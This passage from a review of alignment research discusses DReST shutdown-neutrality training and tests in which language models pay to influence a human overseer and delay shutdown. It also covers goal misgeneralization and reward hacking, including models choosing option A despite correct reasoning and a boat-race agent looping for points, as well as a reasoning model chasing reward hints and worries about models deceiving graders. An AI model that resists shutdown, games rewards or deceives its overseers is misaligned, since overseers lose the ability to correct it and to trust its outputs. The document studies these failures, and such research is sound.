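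The DReST networks were also more useful than the ordinary ones in new gridworlds, which Cullen and colleagues hadn't expected. They suggest that choosing episode lengths at random kept the agents from overfitting. But usefulness depends on the length chosen, and the two groups chose lengths differently. If coins are easier to collect in short episodes, that could explain some of the difference. Separate scores for short and long episodes would help show whether it does.

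The language models' near-perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because the test questions had the same format as the training questions. It matters more whether a model trained to choose evenly between shorter and longer runs will also refuse to give something up for a longer one. The argument that it will relies on an analogy with someone who is happy to decide by tossing a coin and so has no reason to pay to bias it. Thornley and colleagues state this step as an extra assumption about competent agents, so it doesn't follow from the theorem about DReST.

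In the first test of this step, when Llama-3.2-3B could influence a human overseer to delay shutdown, it did so in 91% of cases after ordinary fine-tuning and 47% after DReST. The second figure is hard to interpret, because a model that had learned to answer at random would score about 50%.

The later test is better. In one example, a model writing a speech has a 60% chance of an early shutdown, with a score of 4, and a 40% chance of a late one, with a score of 9. It can spend effort to change the chances to 30% and 70%, but this lowers its score by one point in either case. The expected score still rises from 6.0 to 6.5, so a model that maximizes expected score should make the effort. A neutral model should decline, because its score would be lower whether the shutdown came early or late.

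DReST training roughly halved the average probability of paying to influence shutdown. Qwen's ended at 0.30, down from 0.62, and Llama-3.1-8B's ended at 0.23, down from 0.42. Both final values are well below one half, so random answering doesn't explain the change. Before training, influence was the most likely answer in 59% of questions for Qwen and 53% for Llama. Afterwards, it was the most likely answer in 1% or fewer. In theory, however, a neutral agent never pays, and if the trained models sampled their answers, Qwen would still pay in nearly a third of cases and Llama in nearly a quarter.

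On control questions, Qwen still chose to influence shutdown when this improved the result at each length, as it should. Llama became less likely to do so even then, so it seems to have partly learned to avoid anything that changes the time of shutdown.

### The cost of not caring about time

Thorstad objects that the usefulness score doesn't capture a loss of performance. Suppose a short episode offers 1 coin and a long one offers 10. An agent that always presses the button collects 10 coins, while a perfectly neutral one averages 5.5, yet both score 1 for usefulness. The loss in coins grows without limit as the long episode becomes more valuable, although with two episode lengths it can never exceed half of what the button-pressing agent collects. Thorstad compares the neutral agent to a tax dodger who reasons that, whether or not he goes to jail, he is better off not having paid. The dodger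 ignores how not paying affects his chance of jail, much as the agent ignores how the button affects the episode's length.

Cullen and colleagues had already acknowledged that their measure differs from the ordinary meaning of usefulness. They answer that the even split is meant for training, where the result of each choice is certain. In the real world, results are uncertain, and a neutral agent should act like one that maximizes its expected score but is convinced it can't affect how long it will run. It could then work normally without making random choices about its tasks. They plan to test whether such agents are useful in the ordinary sense.

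That answer removes much of the loss, but some is inherent in DReST. In the speech example, the neutral model gives up half a point of expected score by declining to buy time, which is the behavior DReST is meant to produce. Whether that loss is worth accepting depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without such training. Thorstad thinks the danger is overstated, because a request to shut down is evidence that carrying on would be harmful, and an agent that cares about people's wishes would take it seriously. That argument is reasonable for agents whose values are roughly right, but Cullen and colleagues intend DReST as a backstop for agents whose values are wrong, and those agents may understand the request without caring about it.

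## Whether the findings carry over to language models

Few researchers have run the same experiment on both a small network and a language model. Allchin (2026) did so in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, using a game about keeping count, and the language model showed most of the small network's behaviour.

### A hidden counter, first in a small network and then in Qwen

The agent has to steer a machine whose state it can't see. The machine is a finite automaton with a few states, and each symbol it receives updates its state by a fixed rule. At every step, either the agent picks the symbol or the environment picks one at random, usually with equal chances. The agent sees all the symbols and has to work out the state from them. It earns 1 point if the machine ends in an accepting state. In the simplest version, parity, the state is whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even, and the agent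 earns the point if the number ends even.

The best possible score can be calculated because the rule is known. In parity, an agent that keeps count always wins if it controls the last step and wins half the time if it doesn't, so the best success rate is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Random play wins half the time, or 0.67 of the best rate. Allchin also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to read the true state from the network's activity. Comparing the reward with the probe's accuracy distinguishes an agent that never learned the state from one that learned it but still plays badly.

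The small agent was a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, and had about 63,000 weights. It learned to track the state perfectly under supervised training, so it had the capacity to do so. When it was trained with A2C, its parity score stayed at the random level and the probe's accuracy at chance, even after five times the usual training. PPO raised the average score to about 0.8 of the best score.

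The network failed more often on automata in which, as in parity, no symbol takes two different states to the same next state, so the agent can never forget anything and start afresh. It failed to learn the state in 86 of 103 such automata, compared with 20 of the 50 others. Allchin suggests that random symbols hide the value of early actions. In parity, a single random symbol makes odd and even equally likely, so unless the agent reacts to that symbol later, the final reward carries no information about what the agent did before the symbol.

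The language-model version used Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models, mainly with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Each step became a short text message with arbitrary words for the symbols, so that the model couldn't recognize the puzzle. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Long counts were again hard. For counters with three or more states, supervised fine-tuning recovered about half of the obtainable information about the state in episodes of 8 steps, but only 13 to 25% in episodes of 24. Models with 14 billion parameters did no better at 24 steps than models with 1.5 billion. The choice of optimizer also mattered in the same way. A basic policy-gradient method made the model worse, while PPO learned a task in which the agent only has to reach a state and stay there. Neither method taught the model a five-state counter.

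In an easier seven-state task, where the agent controlled 80% of the steps, all six PPO runs with Qwen plateaued for a time at roughly half to two-thirds of the best score. Five then climbed to about the best score, much as the small network had escaped from random play on a three-state counter. The small network kept its gains, but four of those five Qwen runs collapsed below random play and the fifth fell back to the plateau.

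High reward without an internal record of the state did not reappear in the language model. Allchin attributes this to the starting point. A small network starts with random weights, but the probe could already read the seven-state counter from the 3-billion-parameter model before any training in the experiment, with an accuracy of 0.87 against 0.14 for chance. Training would have had to erase that information to reproduce the result, but it did not. In longer episodes the untrained model lacked the information, but no optimizer raised the reward in those episodes.

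The explanation is convincing for these runs, but the failure's absence from them is weak evidence that Qwen is less prone to it. Among the small networks, only 2 of the 106 automata with an unlearned state gave at least 85% of the best reward, so a few Qwen runs would probably have missed the failure even if it were equally common. Allchin calls the port a feasibility check and leaves it out of the paper's main claims.

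### From "What's 6?" to "always A"

An older example, from *Goal Misgeneralization*, involved no reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues showed Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten dialogues about evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. In each dialogue, the computer asks for the values of exactly two unknowns before answering. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. But given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering 8. Shah and colleagues suggest that its proxy goal was to ask at least one question before answering.

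A reader quoted in *How hard was it to find the examples of goal misgeneralization?* found it awkward to speak of goals in Gopher's case and saw only faulty pattern-matching. That seems fair, because ten examples in a prompt can establish a format, and Gopher may have just followed it. Shah and colleagues were more cautious about their other language-model case, in which InstructGPT gave advice on shoplifting, because the people who rated its training answers may have preferred such advice.

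Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) ran the closest counterpart to CoinRun in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They turned school maths problems into 1,266 multiple-choice questions and always put the correct answer at option A, just as CoinRun always puts the coin at the far right. The reward was correct for every question, so solving the problem and choosing A earned the same reward. They trained ten models from the Qwen2.5, Llama and Gemma families, with three seeds each, using group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They then tested the models on 135 new questions with the answers shuffled.

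Qwen2.5-1.5B then chose A 99% of the time and got 26% of the test questions right, which is about chance. When it was trained on shuffled answers instead, it got 67% right. Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%. The larger Qwen models mostly kept solving the problems.

Many of the affected models could still do the maths. For example, Qwen2.5-3B correctly worked out a price difference of 2 dollars, which was option D, but then answered A. The table shows how often a language model judge found that the reasoning supported the right answer but the chosen option was wrong. "Retrained" models were trained for 200 more steps with shuffled answers.

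| Model | Shuffled answers | Always A | Always A, then retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11% | 43% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 66% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4% | 10% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3% | 5% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 2% | 29% | 11% |

A stricter check, which compares only the last number in the reasoning with the correct answer, gives much lower rates, such as 19% for Qwen2.5-3B after training on A. The pattern is similar, but the rates depend heavily on the measure.

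This is better evidence of a wrong goal than a low score alone, because the skill is visible in the output. The training schedule may have encouraged the split, though. In the first stage the models gave only a letter, and in the second they gave the letter before the reasoning, so they could have learned to choose A before reasoning could affect the answer. Training the models from the start to reason before answering would show how much of the effect remains.

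### Old gridworlds as text

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted the environments of Leike and colleagues to text and trained Qwen2.5 models on four of them. In the boat race, models of every size from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters learned to go back and forth over one arrow. The two largest earned about 22 points of visible reward but scored near 0 on the hidden measure of progress around the track. Before training, all the models scored near the minimum on both, so reinforcement learning produced the gap.

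Çağatan and Zhao think the cause differs from that in ordinary agents, because a language model is competent enough to find the nearest reward at once and so never explores the alternatives. They tried crediting individual steps, prompting the model to explore, showing it more of its own history and rewarding randomness, but none of these solved the problem. In the boat race, though, exploration probably wouldn't have helped. A much larger Qwen3 model that completed laps without being trained on the task earned only 24 points of visible reward, so the visible reward would have given a model that had found both strategies little incentive to complete laps. The flawed reward is enough to explain the result, as it was for small agents.

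The same Qwen3 model scored well in the off-switch gridworld because it mistook the interruption tile, marked "I", for an item to collect. It moved onto the tile and, after being shut down, concluded that it had picked the item up. The hidden measure counts this as accepting interruption.

Looking inside the model can help with such cases. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* describes tests of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model, in mazes 7 to 15 squares wide. The researchers told the model where to go and trained classifiers to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. The best classifier identified about 70% of squares correctly. It placed the agent and the goal near their true positions but reconstructed the walls only vaguely.

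They then checked whether each move made sense on the reconstructed map, and about 83% did. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, 58% on average were right on the map, so the model may often have misjudged the maze rather than pursued something other than the goal. However, the 58% needs a baseline, because two of the four possible moves in open areas often lead towards a goal, so some wrong moves would fit an inaccurate map by chance. At every maze size, the real maze also explained the model's moves at least as well as the single best reconstruction did.

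### What language models have that small agents lack

Pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of text, gives a language model knowledge and habits before it receives any reward. In one test, GPT-OSS-20B could take either of two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it, and it picked up the key 67% of the time. This looks like what the mouse does in Keys and Chests, but nobody had rewarded this model for using keys in these mazes. The researchers suspect that it had learned from text that keys mean progress in games.

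Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, imitate one effect of pretraining. They suppose that a model starts as a mixture of several ready-made policies and that reinforcement learning only changes the weight wᵢ of each. Each weight depends on an adjustable score ηᵢ, with higher scores giving higher weights. If policy i earns an average reward of rᵢ and the whole mixture earns R, gradient ascent changes the score at the rate

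dηᵢ/dt = wᵢ(rᵢ − R).

Policies that earn less than the best one in training eventually lose all their weight, whatever they would have done elsewhere.

To test this, they fine-tuned a model with 1 billion parameters to answer sometimes as "Alice" and sometimes as "Bob". Alice answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and Bob does the reverse. The questions are otherwise identical. Reinforcement learning on label A raised accuracy there from 40% to 63% but lowered it on label B from 40% to zero, because the model came to answer always as Alice. As in the two-state example at the start, an update meant for one situation changed behaviour in another through something the two shared. The result shows that reinforcement learning can select an existing policy without improving the others. It doesn't suggest that ordinary models behave this way, because the failure was built into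 this one.

A small testbed can copy this setup by first training a network to imitate several scripted players. It can't easily copy the breadth of real pretraining, which gives models associations that no experimenter chose, such as an attraction to keys.

Language models can also receive their goal in words. When Çağatan and Zhao told a Qwen3 model to complete laps, its hidden score in the boat race rose from −9 to 22, less than half the 48 that the "thinking" version of the model scored without any stated goal. A model given its goal in words may still pursue a proxy, since every question in the option-A experiment stated the problem to be solved. A small agent can have an extra input that specifies its goal, and an experimenter can make that input conflict with a habit formed in training. But the agent learns what the input means from the same rewards that teach it the habit, whereas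 a language model already understands much of an instruction before such training.

Of the differences between language models and small testbeds, explicit reasoning about reward is the hardest to reproduce in a testbed. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* tests versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from different points in training. The prompt gives an instruction but also hints that an odd number will earn a higher reward. A version from late in reinforcement learning followed the hint more often than an early version or the released o3. The late version stopped following the hint when the label "reward" was changed to "cost" or "loss", but it sometimes followed the hint even after being told that this was unwanted. One of the researchers says they "can't tell" whether it sought reward for its own sake or as a means to something else.

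A small agent can see its score on the screen, but it cannot consider who set the score or whether a warning is a bluff. OpenAI uses the logic of a small testbed to test how beliefs about graders affect a language model. Researchers train one copy of the model on invented documents in which graders reward one coding style and a law requires another. They train a second copy on the same documents with the styles swapped. The difference in how often the two copies use a given style shows how strongly the model follows its beliefs about graders, because any built-in preference for either style cancels out. The maze experiments with gems and lines needed a similar control for which features the network detected more easily.

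Training in several stages is easier to imitate, and *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* does so with sequences of goals. Barzdukas and colleagues tried a language-model version, with policies that answer questions up to a certain year and refuse later ones. Training on questions from 2025 and then from 2026 fixed the refusals for each year in turn, but accuracy on questions from 2027 stayed at zero. None of the original policies answered questions from 2027, so training had no better policy to select, but the result is still useful because it shows that two rounds of training didn't create one.

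### Existence, direction, size and remedy

A result can carry over from small testbeds to language models in several senses. The same failure may occur in both, the same changes may make it better or worse in both, it may be the same size, or the same remedy may work.

Mishra and colleagues provide good evidence that a correct reward can teach a language model a competent but wrong rule, as it did in CoinRun. They deliberately made the correlation perfect, so their result can't be used to estimate how often this happens in commercial training.

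The direction of change has carried over in some cases. In both of Allchin's systems, longer counts were harder and PPO beat the simpler method. Varied training examples stopped the model from learning the proxy in both CoinRun and the option-A experiment. But model size has no consistent effect. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen models largely resisted the option-A rule, while the 8-billion-parameter Llama did not. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes four games with deliberate loopholes, in which more capable models found shortcuts more often. These results may be compatible, because a capable model gains reward by finding a loophole, but gains little from a shortcut when the reward is correct and it can already solve the problem.

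There is little reason to expect effects in language models to be the same size as those in small testbeds. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels removed most of the failure, but Mishra and colleagues tested only fully shuffled answers and answers that were always at A, so they have no comparable threshold. Editing a network also has different effects. Changing a single activation could send the maze mouse to another part of the maze, but replacing activations in GPT-OSS-20B changed the model's moves only when the researchers did it in every layer at once. The strength of a bad habit in training is also a poor guide to how far it will spread. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, two large models reliably learned to cheat on coding tasks, but the tendency carried over only partly to new settings, and the models sometimes passed up obvious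 shortcuts.

Remedies have a mixed record. DReST and the short-sighted training of Farquhar and colleagues both changed behaviour in small networks and language models. Retraining on shuffled answers mostly repaired Qwen2.5-3B on the maths test, but two of the three retrained Qwen2.5-1.5B models still chose A on about 84% of general-knowledge questions. In a separate test, the original A-trained model picked "earning money by killing people" over honest work 84% of the time when it was option A, and never when it was option B. Retraining lowered the rate for option A only to 70%. The CoinRun experiments used varied levels from the start, so their success is evidence about prevention, not repair.

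The regret-based training in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* was tested only in gridworlds, but the option-A questions would suit it well. The method failed in Keys and Chests because the best possible return was hard to estimate. For a multiple-choice question that return is always 1, so the regret is the model's chance of answering wrongly. An experimenter could make an option other than A correct in one question in a thousand, train repeatedly on the questions with the highest regret, and see whether the model still learns to choose A.

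## What the experiments cost and how far a result should move belief

The option-A experiment proposed above would take many training runs of a language model, which few academic groups can afford. Small testbeds are popular largely because each run is cheap. Whether they are worth the money also depends on how much their results should change people's beliefs.

### What a training run costs

Researchers usually measure training in environment steps. In 2017, Leike and colleagues trained each gridworld agent for 1 million steps, while one CoinRun agent takes 200 million. Training the 108 agents in the first analysis of *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* took 324 million steps in total. Brown and Young kept the total low by training 12 agents on one goal each and starting the 96 agents with a second goal from copies of those 12, so each agent added only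 3 million steps.

The number of training steps is a poor guide to how long a run takes. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, 200 million steps of standard training took about 40 minutes on an A100, a data-centre GPU, while the original code for the yellow-line maze took 40 hours per run. Abdel Sadek and colleagues wrote their games in JAX, a library that can run the game on the same chip as the network, and their agent sees a small grid of ones and zeros instead of a colour picture.

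The main experiments took 1,200 GPU-hours, enough for more than 600 runs. The follow-up experiments took another 2,660 hours. They included tests of what the adversary could edit, how long to train and how many channels marked the dish. More than two-thirds of the computing time therefore went on working out what the main result meant. At an assumed price of 2 dollars per GPU-hour, computing for the whole project cost about 7,700 dollars.

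Training a language model takes much more compute. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) gives figures for both kinds of system, and *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026) gives them for reinforcement learning on models of a more useful size. The longest run in the table is from *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025). The whole study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours.

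| One training run | Time |
|---|---|
| Small agent, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* | 30 to 60 minutes on 16 CPU cores |
| Maze mouse, standard training | 40 minutes on one A100 |
| Maze mouse, regret-based training | 80 minutes on one A100 |
| Language model, 0.6 billion parameters, fine-tuning | 8 to 24 A100-hours |
| Language model, 7 or 8 billion parameters, reinforcement learning | 240 to 288 H200-hours |
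| Language model, 8 billion parameters, longest run by Khatri and colleagues | 100,000 GB200-hours |

The H200 and GB200 are faster chips than the A100, so the gap in compute is wider than the gap in hours. Even without adjusting for chip speed, the 1,200 hours used for the main maze experiments would cover only four or five runs of the 7- or 8-billion-parameter models.

Published compute figures also tend to omit some runs. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports 763 GPU-hours for the reinforcement learning of its released model, but excludes tests, discarded runs, retries and ablations. In the original experiments of *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, such unreported runs used about as much compute as the reported ones.

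In a small testbed, the researcher's time may cost more than the computing. Leike and colleagues needed "quite a bit of hyperparameter tuning" before their agents reliably earned even the visible reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues had to build three games, two level generators for each, and programs that calculate the best possible return. If a researcher costs $10,000 a month, three months of this work costs about four times as much as all the GPU time they used. Reusing an existing environment can therefore save more money than shortening the runs.

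### The same question on small and large benchmarks

In *Revisiting Rainbow*, Obando-Ceron and Castro (2020) asked whether researchers would have drawn the same conclusions from small environments as from large ones. The original study of Rainbow, the improved version of DQN described earlier, used 57 Atari games. Training on one game takes about five days on a P100, an older GPU, and five runs per game is a common minimum. The total is 57 × 5 × 5 = 1,425 GPU-days, or 34,200 GPU-hours, before any tuning. A P100 cost about $6,000, or roughly 20 months of the average minimum wage in South America.

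"Revisiting Rainbow" repeated the original Rainbow study on four simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and five miniature Atari games. Each run on the control tasks took less than two hours on a CPU. Combining all of Rainbow's improvements still gave the best overall agent, which was the original study's main conclusion. But learning the whole distribution of possible returns instead of the average, which had helped on Atari, sometimes hurt performance in the small environments when it was the only improvement added to DQN.

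Obando-Ceron and Castro also found that squaring the errors worked much better in every small environment than DQN's usual error measure, which gives less weight to large errors. They then tested this on 60 Atari games. Squared errors with a newer optimizer clearly beat the standard measure with the old optimizer, although with the old optimizer the standard measure tended to do better. The larger test therefore confirmed the result from the small environments but showed that it depended on the optimizer.

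This is encouraging evidence for small testbeds, but it concerns only which algorithm scores higher. Whether an agent has learned the intended goal may depend more on details of the environment.

### How much one result should change a belief

Bayes' rule makes it possible to compare the value of different results. Consider the hypothesis that some phenomenon is general, meaning that it would appear in many kinds of trained system and not just in one testbed. Suppose a reader gives this a probability of 30%. After seeing a result, the reader should believe it with probability

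0.3p / (0.3p + 0.7q),

where p is the probability of getting the result if the phenomenon is general, and q is the probability of getting it if not. The values below are invented.

| Result | p | q | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A demonstration in an environment built to show the phenomenon | 0.9 | 0.5 | 44% |
| A curve that matches a prediction made in advance | 0.6 | 0.05 | 84% |

The curve might show how an agent's return changes as distinguishing levels become rarer. It is less likely than the demonstration to come out as hoped, but if it does, it is much better evidence because that result would be rare if the hypothesis were false.

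The value of q can be about 0.5 even for a phenomenon that isn't general if a team tries up to three games and reports the first one that works. If each game has a 20% chance of showing the effect, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. If the phenomenon is general, a 90% chance of at least one success corresponds to about a 54% chance per game, since 1 − 0.46³ is 90%. If the team had committed to a single game beforehand, success would have raised the reader's belief to 54% instead of 44%, with no extra computing.

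Repeating a demonstration adds less evidence than it seems to. Four independent demonstrations would raise the belief from 30% to 82%, nearly as much as the predicted curve. But four agents with the same kind of network in four similar mazes are far from independent, and ten more seeds in the same maze are even less so. Extra seeds can establish what happens in that maze, but they are weak evidence about other settings.

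Most of the theory tests described earlier fall between the two rows. Elliott and colleagues predicted that a specific measure of complexity would rise at each jump, but not by how much. Brown and Young fitted a model to agents trained in one stage and used it to predict the choices of agents trained in two. Their prediction was detailed and covered a new training procedure, but the architecture and mazes were the same.

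### When nothing happens

A failed demonstration should count for a lot. With the values in the first row, an environment built to show the phenomenon would fail to show it 10% of the time if the phenomenon is general and 50% of the time if not, so a failure would lower the reader's belief from 30% to 8%. This update is right only if the agent was capable of showing the phenomenon, because an agent that is too weak will produce a null result whether or not the phenomenon is general.

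| Chance that the agent was capable enough | Belief after a null result |
|---|---|
| 100% | 8% |
| 50% | 24% |
| 20% | 28% |

Allchin's counting experiments show how easily this can happen. On a three-state counter, A2C earned 0.51 of the best possible reward, barely more than random play. Someone who stopped there might have concluded that reward doesn't teach a network to count. With five times as much training, the score rose to 0.95 and the network learned to track the state. The parity runs described earlier needed a stronger algorithm rather than more training.

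A supervised check like Allchin's shows that the network is large enough, but not that the algorithm is strong enough or the run long enough. All three need to be checked before a null result justifies lowering belief to anywhere near 8%.

The problem is worse for the behaviours that most worry alignment researchers, such as deception. An agent that can't represent its supervisor can't deceive it, so its honesty is not evidence about whether agents with that ability would be honest.

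### The case for small testbeds

The best argument for small testbeds is that researchers can control the experiment. Brown and Young argue that a theory of how training shapes goals needs settings where researchers can vary training systematically, and their 298 agents cover 190 different training sequences. Leike and colleagues chose gridworlds partly because simple environments leave fewer other explanations for a result. Abdel Sadek and colleagues could trace the failure in Keys and Chests to poor regret estimates because they could also calculate the exact regret, which nobody can do for a language model working as an office assistant.

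Language models are also harder to keep stable during training. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran about 120,000 H200-hours of reinforcement learning on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They first had to find settings that made training predictable. Two common stabilizing terms helped on easy problems but made training unstable on hard ones. When an alignment researcher compares two language model runs, the difference may come from this kind of instability.

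When runs take little compute, researchers can repeat them many times, and sometimes they need to. Obando-Ceron and Castro first ran each agent ten times on the control tasks, but the results were too uncertain to interpret. Increasing this to a hundred runs made the results clear and took little extra compute.

Low cost also lets more people check a result. Khatri and colleagues say that relying on large experiments "sidelines most of the academic community".

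Some researchers hope to go beyond collecting facts about small agents and understand why a toy agent pursues the right goal. If they did, they might know how to keep that property in a much larger system. They compare this to understanding a sorting program. A programmer who steps through the program on short lists can learn why it works, and then knows that it will also sort a list of a million items.

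The comparison works because the programmer can read the program, and the same program runs on both lists. A trained network is much harder to read. After months of public work on the maze mouse, researchers could redirect it but couldn't determine whether it has one goal or several. A larger network may also use mechanisms that a small one has no room for. The hope is still reasonable for learning rules, which stay the same as systems grow. For example, the update rule in Q-learning shows why interruptions don't change what it learns, and the experiments showed which implementation details could undermine this property.

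### Objections and what can be said in reply

Cold Takes' *Appendices*, a supplement to an essay by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, makes an objection by analogy. Some aliens learn that a human spaceship will land on their planet in ten years, and they want to know whether humans will conquer them. Experiments on mice would tell them little, and they would probably do better to reason from what they already believe. Cotra worries about AI systems that understand their own training well enough to do whatever earns reward, including deceiving the people who score them, and the models available at the time could not do that.

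Cotra calls the analogy deliberately extreme and sees "significantly more hope" for experiments on small models. A small network and a large one often share a training algorithm, whereas the aliens have no comparable link between mice and human politics. The objection is also weaker for experiments on language models, some of which now reason about how they are graded. It still applies fully to CoinRun agents, which cannot reason about their training, so small reinforcement learning agents like these are close to useless for questions about deception.

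Cotra also describes evidence that would be persuasive. A researcher would show that a model has some ability, such as recognizing red, and then reward behaviour that seems to call for it, such as approaching red objects. Before training, the researcher would correctly predict that the model will do something else, perhaps approach purple objects. Cotra would want many such successes in different areas.

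Cotra wants to see researchers predict how training will fall short of reward-maximizing behaviour. Brown and Young come close, since their model predicts how an earlier goal limits what an agent learns to value in a later one. However, their work covers only one area, and the limit does not reduce the agents' reward.

Another objection is that a surprising result may be an accident of the testbed. Cotra's essay cites the yellow-gem experiment as an example of an agent that seeks yellow things, but later work on colour channels undermined that interpretation. The amount of contrary evidence needed to prevent a wrong goal also differed tenfold between similar mazes. Basing a general argument on such a result is therefore risky. But other researchers found the colour problem because they could retrain the agent hundreds of times, whereas a similar accident in a 100,000-hour run might never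 be discovered.

Leike and colleagues point out that tests can reveal a problem but can't prove that there is none. They regard their gridworlds as a minimal check. An algorithm that behaves badly there is unlikely to be safe in a more complicated environment. A theorem can supply part of what the tests lack, since it covers every case that meets its premises. The experiment then only has to find out which premises fail in practice and how much that matters, though no test can guarantee that the premises will hold in a different system.

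Results can reverse with scale. Khatri and colleagues found that methods that perform better with little compute can perform worse with a lot, and that some choices made training unstable only after several thousand GPU-hours. Yet they could predict the second half of their 100,000 GPU-hour run from a curve fitted to the first half. A trend measured at several scales is therefore a better guide than a ranking at one scale.

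That only partly answers the objection. The prediction covered a doubling of compute for a single model, while a model with 8 billion parameters is about 13,000 times the size of a typical Procgen network. Nobody has shown that a trend in goal misgeneralization continues over that range, and the evidence on transfer so far is mixed.

### Getting more evidence from the same budget

The easiest improvement is to write down, before training, a numerical prediction that could turn out wrong. For example, it follows from the formula of Elliott and colleagues that making counterexamples ten times rarer will delay the switch about twelvefold. This is a stronger test than predicting that rarer counterexamples will make the agent worse, which would come true under almost any theory. Testing a numerical prediction like this requires training at several values of the quantity in the theory, and in the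 corner maze each extra value takes only about 5 GPU-hours for eight seeds of standard training.

Adding a simple baseline takes almost as little effort. Armstrong and colleagues tested a scripted agent that only moves and jumps right. It got the coin almost as often as their standard CoinRun agent, and they think the standard agent's small lead may come only from avoiding monsters. They could have settled that with a baseline that avoids monsters and ignores coins, but not with more test levels.

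It also matters how researchers divide a fixed number of runs. Suppose an effect varies between network architectures as much as it does between seeds, with a standard deviation of 1 in each case. With k architectures and n seeds of each, the standard error of the average effect is the square root of 1/k + 1/(kn). A hundred runs then give the following results:

| Architectures | Seeds of each | Standard error |
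|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.14 |

Training a hundred seeds of one architecture provides a lot of evidence about that architecture and almost none about others. The design in the last row, with one seed per architecture, gives the best estimate of the average but can't separate the effect of the architecture from that of the seed, so ten architectures with ten seeds each is often a sensible compromise. The same reasoning applies to the maze layout, the colour encoding of the input and the training algorithm. Most of the studies described here varied the seed or the training levels and kept a single architecture.

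A researcher who hopes to learn about language models should also save part of the budget for experiments on one. By the figures above, a team could spend 600 GPU-hours on several hundred maze runs and still have enough left for two runs of a 7- or 8-billion-parameter model. Two runs are too few for exploratory work, but they could test one precise prediction that had already held up in the mazes.
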